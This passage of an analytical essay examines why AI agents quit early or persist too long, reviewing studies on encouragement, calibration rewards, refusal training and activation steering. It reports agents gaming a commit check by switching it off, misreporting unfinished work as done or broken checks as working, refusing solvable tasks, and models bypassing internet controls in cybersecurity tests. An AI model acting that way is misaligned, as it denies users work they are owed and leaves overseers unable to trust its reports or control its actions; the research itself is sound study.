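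Anthropic reports no comparison run in which the model had the same time and money without the messages, so it is unclear whether the messages produced the result. Even if they did, they may have done so without making the model more confident. They moved the target, raised the standard from any improvement to something worth publishing, ruled out easier substitutes, and prompted the model to rewrite its instructions. Any of these changes could have helped without changing the model's estimate of its chances. Companies are also more likely to publish successes, and an unknown number of similar conversations may have cost as much money and found nothing.

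The model's early message may have been accurate. There was nothing easy to find, since the new attack took days of work and hundreds of millions of tokens. The mistake was to assume that because a short search wouldn't find anything, no search would. If the climate agent reported that an hour of simple tests had found nothing, the group could decide whether to run harder ones, but if it reported that the cause can't be found, the group would end the project on the same evidence.

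In a second project from the same account, two agents looking for weaknesses in a different security scheme began investigating the same idea. One prematurely rejected it as infeasible, but the other found a way to make it work, and after exchanging messages both agreed that it worked. The human operator mostly just managed the project, so the first agent probably changed its verdict because of the working idea, not encouragement.

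The mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried an AI system called AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, and it improved slightly on the best known solutions to 23. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Gómez-Serrano recalls that the system seemed to work better when the prompt included encouragement such as "You can do this", and says the team doesn't know why.

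### Why a model might underrate itself

Sean Goedecke's *AI models need moral support to make discoveries* argues that language models became able to solve long-standing mathematical problems before they had learned that they could. This is probably because a model's training text describes earlier, weaker models, though Goedecke only implies this. He expects the problem to shrink as reports of AI discoveries enter the training data. Models may also find such reports while researching a problem.

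Goedecke's examples include much simpler tasks. Early coding agents that had to review every file in a project would check a few, decide that the request was unreasonable, and stop. Given the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with ten discs, DeepSeek-R1 calculated that the solution took 1,023 moves and then wrote that it couldn't generate them all by hand, although a language model can write out a thousand moves. Goedecke thinks developers have mostly fixed this kind of refusal, but he doesn't know how.

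Goedecke acknowledges that the refusals are hard to interpret, because a model that declines to write a thousand lines may have some accurate knowledge of its output limit. A model that does attempt the task may still be unable to finish it. Goedecke found that a small model without the tendency to refuse attempted the puzzle with eight discs but failed about halfway through.

His explanation also has to fit the many forecasts that were too high. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, for example, greatly overrated its chances of settling open conjectures. That model chose its own problems, whereas Anthropic's researcher assigned one with a reputation for being hopeless. A model may overrate itself on problems that little has been written about and underrate itself on famous ones. This is only a guess, but if it is right, raising the model's confidence on every problem would make it overrate itself even more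 on the obscure ones.

### An attempt on the Riemann hypothesis

In August 2026, Anthropic described another case in which encouragement came before a discovery. Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, told an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns a function that describes how the prime numbers are distributed, and states that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on a single line.

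The model tried 650 ideas and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. He contributed mostly messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". The model did not prove the hypothesis, but it improved a related result by showing that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous best of 41.6%.

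Anthropic thinks the encouragement helped the model overcome its initial doubt that it could make meaningful progress. Anthropic suggests the model may have learned in training how hard open problems are and how limited AI models are, which is close to Goedecke's explanation. But as in the AES case, the encouragement came with a much larger effort, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

Whether the model underrated itself depends on what counts as success. It was right to doubt that it would prove the hypothesis in that attempt, but wrong to doubt that it would find anything worthwhile. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* emphasised that a proof was no closer than before. An agent that reports a single probability of success for an ambitious project can obscure the difference between reaching the main goal and finding something useful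 along the way. A group that hears only "almost certain to fail" may then cancel work that would have produced something else of value.

The 650 failures were also weaker evidence than they would be if all attempts were alike, as the stopping model assumes. The second round went much deeper than the first, and the failure of quick ideas is little help in predicting whether a long, coordinated search will succeed.

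*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, written as 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. Independent mathematicians verified every step the next day with several proof-checking programs. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Because an expert chose the direction, the proof does not test the effect of encouragement. But it does show that the failed attempt in August, about three months earlier, did not mean the problem was beyond AI.

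### A controlled test of early quitting

One experiment changed a single feature of a task and held the rest fixed. It tested Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model that does not write out its reasoning before it acts. The model had to add a small file to a Python program, set up an automatic check for type errors, and then commit its changes (record them in the program's history). A type error is a place where the code uses the wrong kind of data or does not declare the kind properly. The check blocks any commit while such errors remain, and the model had instructions to fix any that came up.

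The program already contained errors, and the experimenters varied how many. They ran each version 100 times.

| Existing errors | Quit without committing | Quit without editing any code to fix errors | Median steps before quitting | Committed by a workaround | Committed after fixing the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 | 1 | 56 | 25 | 15 |
| 51 | 64 | 50 | 20 | 33 | 0 |
| 258 | 76 | 71 | 17 | 22 | 0 |

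The rows don't add up to 100 because a few runs ended without either quitting or committing. Workarounds, such as switching off the check, did not become detectably more common as the number of errors rose, but the experiment could only have detected a change of about 19 runs in 100 or more. The number of errors did clearly affect effort. Almost every run that quit had tried to fix something when there were ten errors, but almost none had when there were 258.

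The model had the details of every error, but its output didn't include an estimate of how long the repairs would take. It seems to have reacted to the number of errors. That number happened to be a reasonable guide to the repair time, because each error took about one line to fix, but the model never checked this.

The experimenters then added a paragraph about grading to the version with 258 errors. One wording gave full credit for a clean commit and nothing for partial repairs. The other gave credit in proportion to the share of errors fixed. Under all-or-nothing grading, one run in 100 started a genuine repair, which the experimenters confirmed with the type checker. With partial credit, 41 did. The original instructions, which didn't mention grading, had produced two, so mentioning a grade did not by itself increase repairs.

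The two wordings differed in the stated incentive, and neither described the model's abilities or its chance of success. An agent would have good reason to respond to the change even if its beliefs stayed the same. Suppose it expects to fix 60 of the 258 errors before it runs out of steps. Those repairs earn nothing under all-or-nothing grading but 23% of the full grade under partial credit. No run could have fixed every error within the 100-step limit, so an agent that quit at once lost nothing under all-or-nothing grading.

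The paragraph may also have worked because defining the score as the share of errors fixed made clear that repairs were the main part of the job. In one run under all-or-nothing grading, the model had ended by claiming that the existing errors were not part of the requirements, even though the instructions said to fix them. The experiment can't separate the effect of a better incentive from that of a clearer task. Either way, a developer could have got more effort from this model without making it more optimistic.

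Partial credit had limits too. None of the 41 runs finished, and 12% of runs used a workaround under both kinds of grading. One run scored 0.996 because the checker reported only one remaining error. That was a syntax error, which normally stops the checker from looking for others, so the true number of errors was probably higher. The model wrote that errors remained throughout the program, but also that it had met the essential requirements.

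### Premature abandonment in research

Research agents face a harder version of the same decision, because a failed experiment may mean that the idea is wrong or only that the code has a bug. In *AGON*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe a research system in which language models propose ideas, run experiments, criticise the results and draft papers. They deployed it in more than ten fields and catalogued its failures. In one type, which they call premature abandonment, the system concludes that an idea is infeasible after a first experiment gives a negative result, whereas an experienced scientist would first suspect a bug.

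Sun and colleagues attribute this to a lack of motivation, and compare the system unfavourably with a cat that spends 20 days trying to open a locked food container. But an agent that underestimates how often its code has bugs could behave the same way. Suppose an idea has a 50% chance of being sound, an unsound idea always fails, and bugs are so common that a sound idea fails its first test 80% of the time. After one failure, the chance that the idea is sound should fall only to 44%. An agent so overconfident in its code that it expects a sound idea to pass 90% of the time would lower its estimate to 9% and give up on the idea.

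After repeated failures, the part of the system that assigns work began to treat further effort as futile. It announced that it was waiting for a human decision when none was needed, which wasted a whole night of computing. In other cases, the system declared a project ready to write up before its key experiments were finished. Sun and colleagues regard this as a disguised form of giving up, which is harder to catch than an open admission of defeat because it looks like progress.

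The same system also persisted where it should have changed course. When an approach gave mediocre results, it kept training with the same algorithm and settings until a person ordered it to explore. It also announced breakthroughs on weak evidence. In one project, a measure of training error fell from 0.37 to 0.09, and the system reported that the model was learning, although the model's success rate on the real task stayed at zero.

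These are field observations, and Sun and colleagues don't count how often each failure happened. They are also inconsistent about the remedy for premature abandonment. Their main inventory lists it as a visible failure that a second, critical agent can correct, but another table lists it among the failures that no agent in the system can notice.

### Persisting with problems a model can't solve

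Failure to stop is easiest to measure on puzzles. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave models a set of numbers to combine by arithmetic into a target, and made the puzzles harder by adding numbers. Without special instructions, the five models they tested almost never admitted that they could not find a solution, however often they failed. Asked to make 0.3 from 1, 5, 6, 8 and 9, one model produced an expression that equals 0.6 and claimed it equalled 0.3. Guan and colleagues call such attempts futile reasoning. More than half contained a plausible but false solution, and in most of the rest the model kept proposing combinations without end.

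Asking the models to admit when they couldn't solve a puzzle helped some of them, but not enough. When asked to do this, Qwen3-32B still answered a puzzle it should have refused in 20% of cases, and in 3.4% it refused one it could have solved. The overconfident attempts used two to three times as many tokens as a proper refusal.

The 20% figure needs careful interpretation because Guan and colleagues counted a puzzle as unsolvable if the model solved it in at most half of its attempts. A puzzle the model solves 40% of the time therefore counts as "unsolvable", even though the model could usually solve it by trying several times and checking its sums. Attempting such a puzzle may be reasonable, but presenting a wrong answer as correct is still a mistake.

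Ordinary reinforcement learning increased the share of failures that were wrong answers rather than refusals. For Qwen3-8B, that share rose from 66% to 99% after training with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. A refusal earned the same as a wrong answer, so guessing was worthwhile whenever the model had any chance of being right.

Guan and colleagues changed the reward for an honest refusal to 0. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1, so answering now has a higher expected reward than refusing only when the chance of being correct is above 50%. A developer could require more certainty by making the penalty for a wrong answer larger. Changing it to −9 would raise the threshold to 90%.

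The new reward alone had no effect on the 8-billion-parameter model, which refused so rarely during training that it had almost no rewarded refusals to learn from. Guan and colleagues solved this common exploration problem by taking the model's failed attempts, replacing the false answer in each with an admission of failure and a summary of what the model had tried, and adding the results to the training data. Wrong answers fell to 7% of the 8-billion-parameter model's failures and to 1% of a 14-billion-parameter model's. Both models also solved slightly more puzzles than before training.

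The benefit carried over only partly to Sudoku, which neither model had practised. Wrong answers still made up 43% of one model's failures and 36% of the other's. The larger model's success rate also dropped from 51% to 45%, so teaching it to stop made it fail some puzzles it could have solved.

### Knowing when not to act

An agent with access to a bank account or a booking system can do more harm by continuing than one that only writes wrong answers. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated offices, shops and similar settings. The agent should complete the first task in each pair, but the second has one change that means it should refuse or ask a question. For example, in both tasks of one pair a user wants a briefing based on the approved 2024 version of a policy document, but in the second the official register lists the 2025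 version as the approved one.

An agent scores only if it handles both tasks in a pair correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses gets zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. On average, models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed, but held back in only 59.1% of the tasks where they should have. Models that were better at completing tasks were not generally better at stopping.

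The agents often had the information they needed. When the problem appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures happened after one of the agent's tools had returned the warning sign. Agents were no more careful when an action would change something than when the user only wanted a report. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, when reporting the problem could no longer get the seat back.

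Agents may need explicit instructions about when to quit, as well as permission to do so. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models in 144 risky situations with ambiguous instructions. Telling the models that they could quit raised their average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Telling them exactly when they must quit, such as when they couldn't rule out harmful consequences, raised it by 0.40. Their average helpfulness score fell by only 0.03.

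The loss of helpfulness may be larger in ordinary work. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks under the stricter instructions, and its helpfulness hardly changed, partly because it had scored only about 1 out of 3 before. Bonagiri and colleagues designed the test around situations where quitting is often right, and did not include a matching set of safe tasks where quitting would be a mistake. A long-horizon agent with the same instructions might stop at every uncertainty.

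An agent should also stop when the only way forward is one it has no permission to take. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 some of the company's models took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests, including bypassing the controls meant to keep them off the internet.

### Training that changes how long an agent persists

Developers can also change an agent's persistence without intending to. Many agents learn by imitating recorded runs of a stronger model, and developers often cut long recordings short to save time. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained four copies of Qwen3-8B on the same 59,407 recordings, keeping at most about the first 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens of each. They gave each copy eight attempts at every problem in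 a command-line set.

| | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts, all tasks | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Updating an old Fortran program (of 8) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Writing a simple web scraper (of 8) | 2 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Editing a file in the program Vim (of 8) | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

The copy trained on the shortest stretches tended to stop after an error, probably because the early part of a recording rarely shows the stronger model recovering from a failure. On the web scraper task, for example, it detected the bug but accepted the result anyway. Training on longer stretches taught the model to recover. The copy trained on the longest stretches succeeded in seven of eight attempts at the Fortran task, which can't be completed without repairing a failed build.

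That copy also kept working when it should have stopped. In some failed attempts at the web scraper, it had a working program, noticed a small formatting problem, and broke the program while trying to fix it. Across all tasks, it had no more successes in total than the copy trained on 12,000 tokens, and its successful runs took more steps on average (12.7 compared with 10.8).

Dang and colleagues describe this as a shift from too little persistence to too much. The evidence for too much persistence is weaker. Performance on their two main examples, the web scraper and Vim tasks, doesn't get steadily worse with longer training, because the copy trained on 12,000 tokens did worse on both than the one trained on 16,000. In the Vim task, the copy trained on the shortest stretches had the longest runs. Dang and colleagues also warn that a difference of one or two successes in eight attempts could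 be chance.

Tasks differ in how much persistence helps, but the totals don't show this. Between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, 11 tasks improved and 13 got worse, so the gains and losses almost cancelled out. Dang and colleagues then took the copy trained on 8,000 tokens and continued its training only on the longer recordings whose later parts it could already predict best. With the best selection, successes rose from 110 to 126. Choosing examples of persistence carefully may therefore help an agent more than adding more of them.

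### How one model can overstate its success and still quit early

Optimism about finished work can cause an agent to stop too early. Whether to continue with a draft solution depends on how much further work would improve its chances. Suppose a coding agent's patch has a 30% chance of being right, an hour of testing and repair would raise this to 60%, a correct patch is worth 10, and the hour uses resources worth 1. The hour has a net value of 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2, so the agent should continue. But if the agent thinks the patch is 90% likely to be right and that the hour would raise this to 95%, it calculates a net value of 0.05 × 10 − 1 = −0.5, so it stops and reports a 90% chance that the patch is right.

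Agents can reach such a false sense of completion by replacing the task with an easier one. Sun and colleagues cite DeployBench, a benchmark in which 97 of 154 failures happened because the agent stopped after checking a weaker target than the task required. Some runs in the type-error experiment ended similarly. In one, the check blocked the model's commit because of 258 errors, and the model reported that the check was working exactly as intended. This could be called giving up if judged only by the model's effort, or overconfidence if judged only by its report.

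The two mistakes can also happen at different stages of the same task. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, the forecasts for Claude's runs were too low late in the work and far too high once there was a finished patch to read. An agent that acted on such forecasts might quit during the work or, if it finished, would exaggerate its success.

An agent may also be too pessimistic about some tasks and too optimistic about others. A model may call a famous problem impossible because that claim appears in its training text, and call its own patch correct because the patch looks like ones that work. Lowering all its estimates would make its final reports more accurate but give it more reason to quit before or during the work. Raising them would have the opposite effects. If the climate agent had both faults, the group would need to separately correct the agent's estimate of what further searching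 could find and its claim to have found the cause.

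## What happens when an agent's confidence is changed

As with people, a correlation between an agent's confidence and its persistence doesn't show that one causes the other. To test that, researchers have to change the confidence while keeping the task the same. One way to do this is activation steering, in which they find a direction in the model's internal activity that separates two states, such as high and low confidence. They then add that direction to the activity while the model works, and record what changes.

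### Steering the value axis

Jiang and colleagues measured path optimism in Qwen3-8B with a "value axis", which they built from 300 conversations about 50 hidden rules, such as "include a dash". On 25 new rules, the axis distinguished text written before the model satisfied the rule from text written afterwards, with an AUC above 0.95. In competition mathematics, activity along the axis fell sharply just before the model changed its approach.

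To test whether the axis affects behaviour, they gave the model 400 partial solutions and asked whether each would reach the right answer. The model said "yes" more often when steered up and less often when steered down. The effect reversed when they asked whether the answer would be wrong, so steering doesn't just make the model agreeable. The same steering also changed how often the model backtracked, which they measured by counting solutions with a phrase such as "Wait" or "On second thought". About 35% of solutions contained such a phrase without steering, with fewer when the model was steered up and more when it was steered down.

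The intervention therefore changed both what the model reported and what it did. If the climate agent works the same way, making it more optimistic about the explanation it is testing would make it slower to consider others. The delay would hurt if the explanation were wrong, but if it were correct, the agent would avoid needless backtracking. Jiang and colleagues measured how often the model backtracked but didn't measure how often it was right.

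Steering up also made the model's programs shorter, with fewer comments. One published example shows three versions of a program that should decide whether sorting parts of one string can turn it into another. The version steered down contains a long, rambling comment, and the version steered up contains none. Steering did not affect correctness in this example. Given "ba" and "ab", all three versions answer no, although sorting "ba" gives "ab".

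The axis seems to represent path optimism rather than option optimism. When the researchers steered along it at one word in a list of options, the model didn't choose that word more often. They built another direction by comparing the paragraphs before and after the model's first positive feedback, and steering along that one raised how often the model chose the word from 38% to 44%. The effect is small and concerns only picking words from a list, but it suggests that a developer might be able to make a model more likely to try new options without making it more likely to stick with its current approach.

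Training can accidentally shift a model along the axis. Jiang and colleagues used rewards to train 50 copies of the model, each to prefer a particular word, such as "keyboard". They then asked 20 of the copies to use their preferred word when naming things in a program, a task unrelated to the training. These copies behaved more confidently, writing fewer comments than when they used other words, much as they would if steered up the axis.

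*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* describes models trained in a maze of neutral symbols and compares their internal activity on rewarded and punished routes. Steering towards the punished side caused uncertainty, refusals and "pathological backtracking", and steering towards the rewarded side did the opposite. The same directions also worked on models that had never seen the maze. Lowering a model's confidence is therefore an unreliable way to make it explore, because it may doubt sound steps or refuse the task instead of finding anything new. These results come mainly from one small model, but the paper reports a related direction in several model families.

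### Confidence and the decision to answer

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler decision, whether to answer a question or decline. They gave models factual questions with four possible answers, first without and then with an option to decline. GPT-4o declined 57% of the questions when it could. Its confidence in the first round, measured by the probability it gave its chosen answer, predicted which questions it would decline far better than question difficulty did. It was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%.

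They then steered Gemma 3 27B, an open model, on 500 questions:

| | Strongest steering down | Strongest steering up |
|---|---|---|
| Questions declined | 66.5% | 7.0% |
| Accuracy on questions answered | 59.2% | 53.7% |
| Right answers per 100 questions | 20 | 50 |
| Wrong answers per 100 questions | 14 | 43 |

The last two rows follow from the first two. Steering up produced about 30 more right answers per 100 questions and about 29 more wrong ones, so the confident version is better only if a wrong answer does less harm than a right answer does good. Accuracy on the questions answered fell only slightly, which means the model had been declining some questions it would have gotten right.

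Steering could have changed the model's confidence or its decision rule, meaning how much confidence it required. Kumaran and colleagues separated the two with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. They attributed 67.1% of the effect to shifts in confidence and 26.2% to a changed decision rule.

The 67.1% is weaker evidence than it looks. The confidence measure compares the probability of the best answer with the probability of declining, and the model chooses whichever option is most probable, so a large enough shift in the measure changes the decision by definition. The researchers also built the steering direction from the gap between the same two probabilities, so it may represent readiness to answer as much as belief that the answer is right. The GPT-4o result avoids this problem because the model couldn't decline when the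 researchers measured its confidence, but that result is only a correlation.

In a final experiment, the researchers told models to decline whenever their confidence was below a stated level. Both that level and the model's own confidence affected how often it declined. A developer can therefore use an instruction to change when a model declines without changing its confidence, though the wording matters. One version of the instruction had almost no effect on Gemma until the required confidence reached 80%, and the researchers had to try 20 paraphrases to find one it followed well.

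### Trying to steer persistence

A developer who could steer persistence directly would not need to inflate an agent's confidence. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, tried this kind of steering on five traits of an agent built on a mid-sized Qwen model. Yap wrote pairs of prompts that should bring out or suppress each trait, found internal directions that distinguished the two kinds of prompt, and used these directions to steer the agent in 50 scenarios.

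Steering autonomy reduced the agent's requests for help from the user from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario and increased its other tool calls, such as running code or searching the web, from 0.30 to 2.10. Steering persistence had no statistically reliable effect at any strength, and the stronger settings made the agent ask for less help without doing anything else instead.

Yap measured persistence by the number of turns, and the scenarios lasted at most five turns, so an agent had little room to persist. The result doesn't rule out steering persistence over a long task. But all five directions mainly changed whether the agent acted alone or deferred to the user, so a direction labelled "persistence" may control something else.

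Yap also found that a direction can predict a trait without controlling it. The directions for willingness to take risks and eagerness to use tools predicted their traits about equally well, but only the tool-use direction changed behaviour in the intended way. The same may be true of confidence. An internal signal that predicts when an agent will quit is useful for monitoring, but changing it may not keep the agent going.

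### Intending to explore

An agent that intends to explore may still fail to do so. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, had five models search for the best protein variant, reaction conditions or similar target. In each of ten rounds, the models proposed between three and ten experiments and then saw the results. A separate language model read their reasoning and rated how strongly they intended to explore.

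The models mentioned exploration in their reasoning 92% of the time. But a stronger stated intention to explore did not correlate with more novel or rarer choices, and correlated only weakly with how much new ground the choices covered. The models stayed close to experiments they had already seen. Only one of the statistical methods in the comparison stayed closer, and it changes a single component of the best candidate so far.

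Akke and colleagues argue that the models sincerely meant to explore, as they claimed, but lacked the ability. Explicitly telling the models to explore changed none of the paper's measures of exploration. Giving them a statistical tool that estimated uncertainty helped somewhat. Removing the list of past experiments from the prompt, so that the data reached the models only through the tool, helped much more. The models then favored uncertain options about as much as Thompson sampling does, and their choices better matched their stated intentions.

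Some of that improvement may have come from the tool, which recommended candidates for the model to choose from. More exploration also didn't reliably improve results, partly because local search works well on some of the problems. Still, these models were already willing to explore, so encouragement probably wouldn't have helped them much. If the climate agent keeps proposing small variations on explanations it has already tested, the group could give it a measure of which explanations remain uncertain, or have a fresh copy propose ideas without seeing the log.

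### Rewarding correct answers and honest confidence

Steering changes a model only while someone applies it, whereas training changes it permanently. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to answer a question and then state its confidence q. The reward was

1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer, and −q² for a wrong one.

This is correctness minus Brier loss. Because the model states q after answering, the best q is the true chance p. An honest model then expects

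p − p(1 − p) = p²,

which increases with p, so it should also give the answer most likely to be right. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, doesn't guarantee this. With it, an honest model expects about −0.19 from an answer that has a 50% chance of being right and 0 from one that is certainly wrong, so it would do better to fail on purpose.

Damani and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several passages, some of which they had removed. They tested the copies on similar questions and on six other question sets.

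| | Before training | Trained for correctness only | Trained for correctness minus Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, similar questions | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy, other sets | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

Training for correctness alone produced a model whose confidence did not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. It was wrong 37% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUC of 0.50, the same scores as a model that always claimed certainty. The combined reward fixed most of this with almost no loss of accuracy. On mathematics, it gave a calibration error of 0.10 instead of 0.26 and an accuracy of 72.7% instead of 72.9%. Asking the model trained for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating it helped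 much less, lowering its calibration error on the similar questions only to 0.34.

The model answers each question once, so these experiments don't involve persistence. But the formula p² suggests that the combined reward could discourage it on hard tasks. Suppose an hour of extra work would raise an agent's chance of success from 5% to 10%. A reward for correctness alone would rise by 0.05, while the combined reward would rise by only 0.0075, from 0.0025 to 0.01. If the hour uses resources worth 0.01, the agent should do the work under the first reward and skip it under the second, even with the same accurate beliefs. On easy tasks the effect is the opposite. Going from 90% to 95% raises the combined reward by 0.0925, compared with 0.05 for correctness alone.

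In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe a related weakness they call "safe failure". Under the combined reward, right and wrong answers both score 0 when given with zero confidence. They tried reducing the weight on the Brier loss to a third, and designed a new reward in which every right answer earns at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0. If this reward gives equal weight to confidence in right and wrong answers, a model still maximizes its expected reward by reporting its confidence honestly. With both weights set to 1, an honest model expects p + p², and the extra hour adds 0.0575. The developer can therefore reward calibration without making long shots less attractive.

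Xuan and colleagues used their rewards to train agents that search for answers. Calibration error fell by up to 68%, and accuracy under the new reward stayed close to that of agents trained mainly for correctness. They chose search agents first because web search had made a small model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code had made it less confident in them. On one set of questions that the model got wrong both with and without search, its average confidence rose from 86% without search to 97% after training with search.

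### Training forecasts at every step

A long-horizon agent needs forecasts before it has an answer. Hathidara trained an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B to state, with every action, its chance of eventually completing the task. The agent made six attempts at each task in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. The training scored every forecast in an attempt against that attempt's final outcome, so "60%" at the third step earned a better score if the attempt succeeded. The training also rewarded success itself. Hathidara tried four versions of the calibration reward, all based on the Brier score.

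| | Before training | After training, four versions |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 20.1% | 18.9% to 20.3% |
| Average stated confidence | 47.5% | 8.2% to 16.3% |
| Calibration error | 0.42 | 0.05 to 0.12 |
| Brier score | 0.250 | 0.044 to 0.054 |
| AUC, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74 to 0.79 |

Average confidence fell below the 20% completion rate because failed attempts contribute more steps, and only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. Much of the improvement in calibration came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeded, but the higher AUC shows it also learned something about which tasks it could do. A control agent trained only to write its confidence in the right format did not reliably improve on either measure.

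The agent's stated confidence fell by two thirds or more, but it completed about as many tasks as before. This is the most relevant result for a developer who worries that honesty will make an agent less effective. In a second game, TextWorld, the share of tasks completed rose from 14.6% to 26.2%, although the reward for success may explain that increase.

An unchanged completion rate doesn't show that the agent's persistence was unchanged, because the agent might have tried fewer approaches and chosen them better. Both games are also much shorter than a day's work. Hathidara's main comparisons cover success and forecast quality, not retries or the variety of approaches the agent tried.

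### Rewarding refusal

Training that lets a model decline to answer is closer to a test of giving up. In one such reward scheme, a right answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ. Guan and colleagues' puzzle training uses this scheme with λ = 1. To maximize its expected reward, a model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that training with this reward can instead teach a model to always decline.

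Suppose λ is 4.5, which puts the threshold for answering at 82%. Half of a model's questions are easy, with a 90% chance that it answers correctly, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. Answering an easy question scores 0.45 on average and answering a hard one loses 2.85, so a model that answers everything averages −1.2. It should learn to answer only the easy ones, which would raise its average to about 0.23. But if its tendency to answer depends partly on something all the questions share, it will also learn from the large losses on hard questions to decline easy ones.

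The model then has trouble recovering. The rate at which training changes its tendency to answer is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is how often it answers. This factor is 0.25 when P is 50% and about 0.01 when P is 1%. The usual penalty for moving away from the reference model should pull it back, but the penalty's effect shrinks by the same factor. Meanwhile, the average reward climbs from −1.2 towards 0, so a developer watching the reward would see steady improvement.

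Che and colleagues confirmed the collapse in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Within ten training steps, it stopped answering questions it could still solve. A 7-billion-parameter model eventually recovered in a single run. Like the pessimist in the stopping model, a model that always declines to answer gets no results that could correct it.

Their remedy is to train the model to answer every question and report its confidence, reward it for correctness and calibration, and apply the threshold only once the model is deployed. Because the model always answers during training, it keeps learning what it can do. This increased the number of questions answered, accuracy and calibration. So the collapse came from rewarding refusal during training, and teaching the model to report its confidence accurately helped prevent it.

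Search agents have a similar problem. In one setting in *EchoSpec* (2026), the penalty for a wrong answer was only 0.1, so an agent should have answered whenever its chance of being right was above about 9%. Within 50 training steps, it was declining to answer 61% to 79% of answerable questions. The cause was a common step in the training algorithm that rescales rewards, and removing that step made the agent's behaviour depend on the size of the penalty again. *EchoSpec* also adds a bonus for finding the relevant evidence. The agent receives it whether it answers or declines, so the bonus encourages searching without changing how sure the agent must be to answer.

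*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) attributes "lazy refusal" to declining being much easier than a search with many steps. Its reward for declining falls as the model's success rate on a question rises, and the paper adjusts this reward further to encourage searching. In both cases, the developers made the agent search more by changing the rewards for searching or declining, and did not need to raise its confidence.

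### The missing experiment

None of these studies directly tests whether calibration makes an agent less persistent. That would require training one copy of an agent with a reward for calibrated forecasts and another without it, then giving both long tasks that they may abandon. Researchers would count how often each copy retried, how many different approaches it tried, and how many tasks it finished. No such experiment seems to have been published.

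Such an experiment would also have to control for other effects of training. Dang and colleagues made their agents persist longer just by training them on longer recordings, with no reward for confidence or calibration. On the Vim task, the copy trained on recordings of up to 16,000 tokens averaged 23 steps per run, while the copy trained on recordings of up to 8,000 tokens averaged 13. If agents trained for calibration saw shorter recordings than the agents they were compared with, they might quit sooner for that reason alone.

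Existing results suggest two possible outcomes of calibration training. If stated confidence and the tendency to continue depend on the same internal state, as they seem to in Qwen3-8B, correcting an inflated forecast could make an agent backtrack more and perhaps quit earlier. Training might instead change only how the agent turns that state into a number, which would improve its forecasts without changing its work. Measuring activity along the value axis before and after training would help distinguish these outcomes.

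## Acting on an assumption without believing it

If correcting an agent's forecasts made it quit earlier, that would be because of how the agent works, since rationality wouldn't require it to quit earlier. Several philosophers argue that a person can sensibly plan on something while thinking it is probably false, though they disagree about whether the person's beliefs should stay the same.

### Acceptance and belief

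Acceptance means treating a proposition as a premise for planning in some context, without necessarily believing it. In *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, Bratman (1992) argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept something in one context and not in another. He distinguishes acceptance from pretending and from supposing something for the sake of argument. In *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, Soter gives the example of a lawyer who thinks her client is guilty but reasons from the premise that he is innocent when she is in court, though not when she is at brunch with friends.

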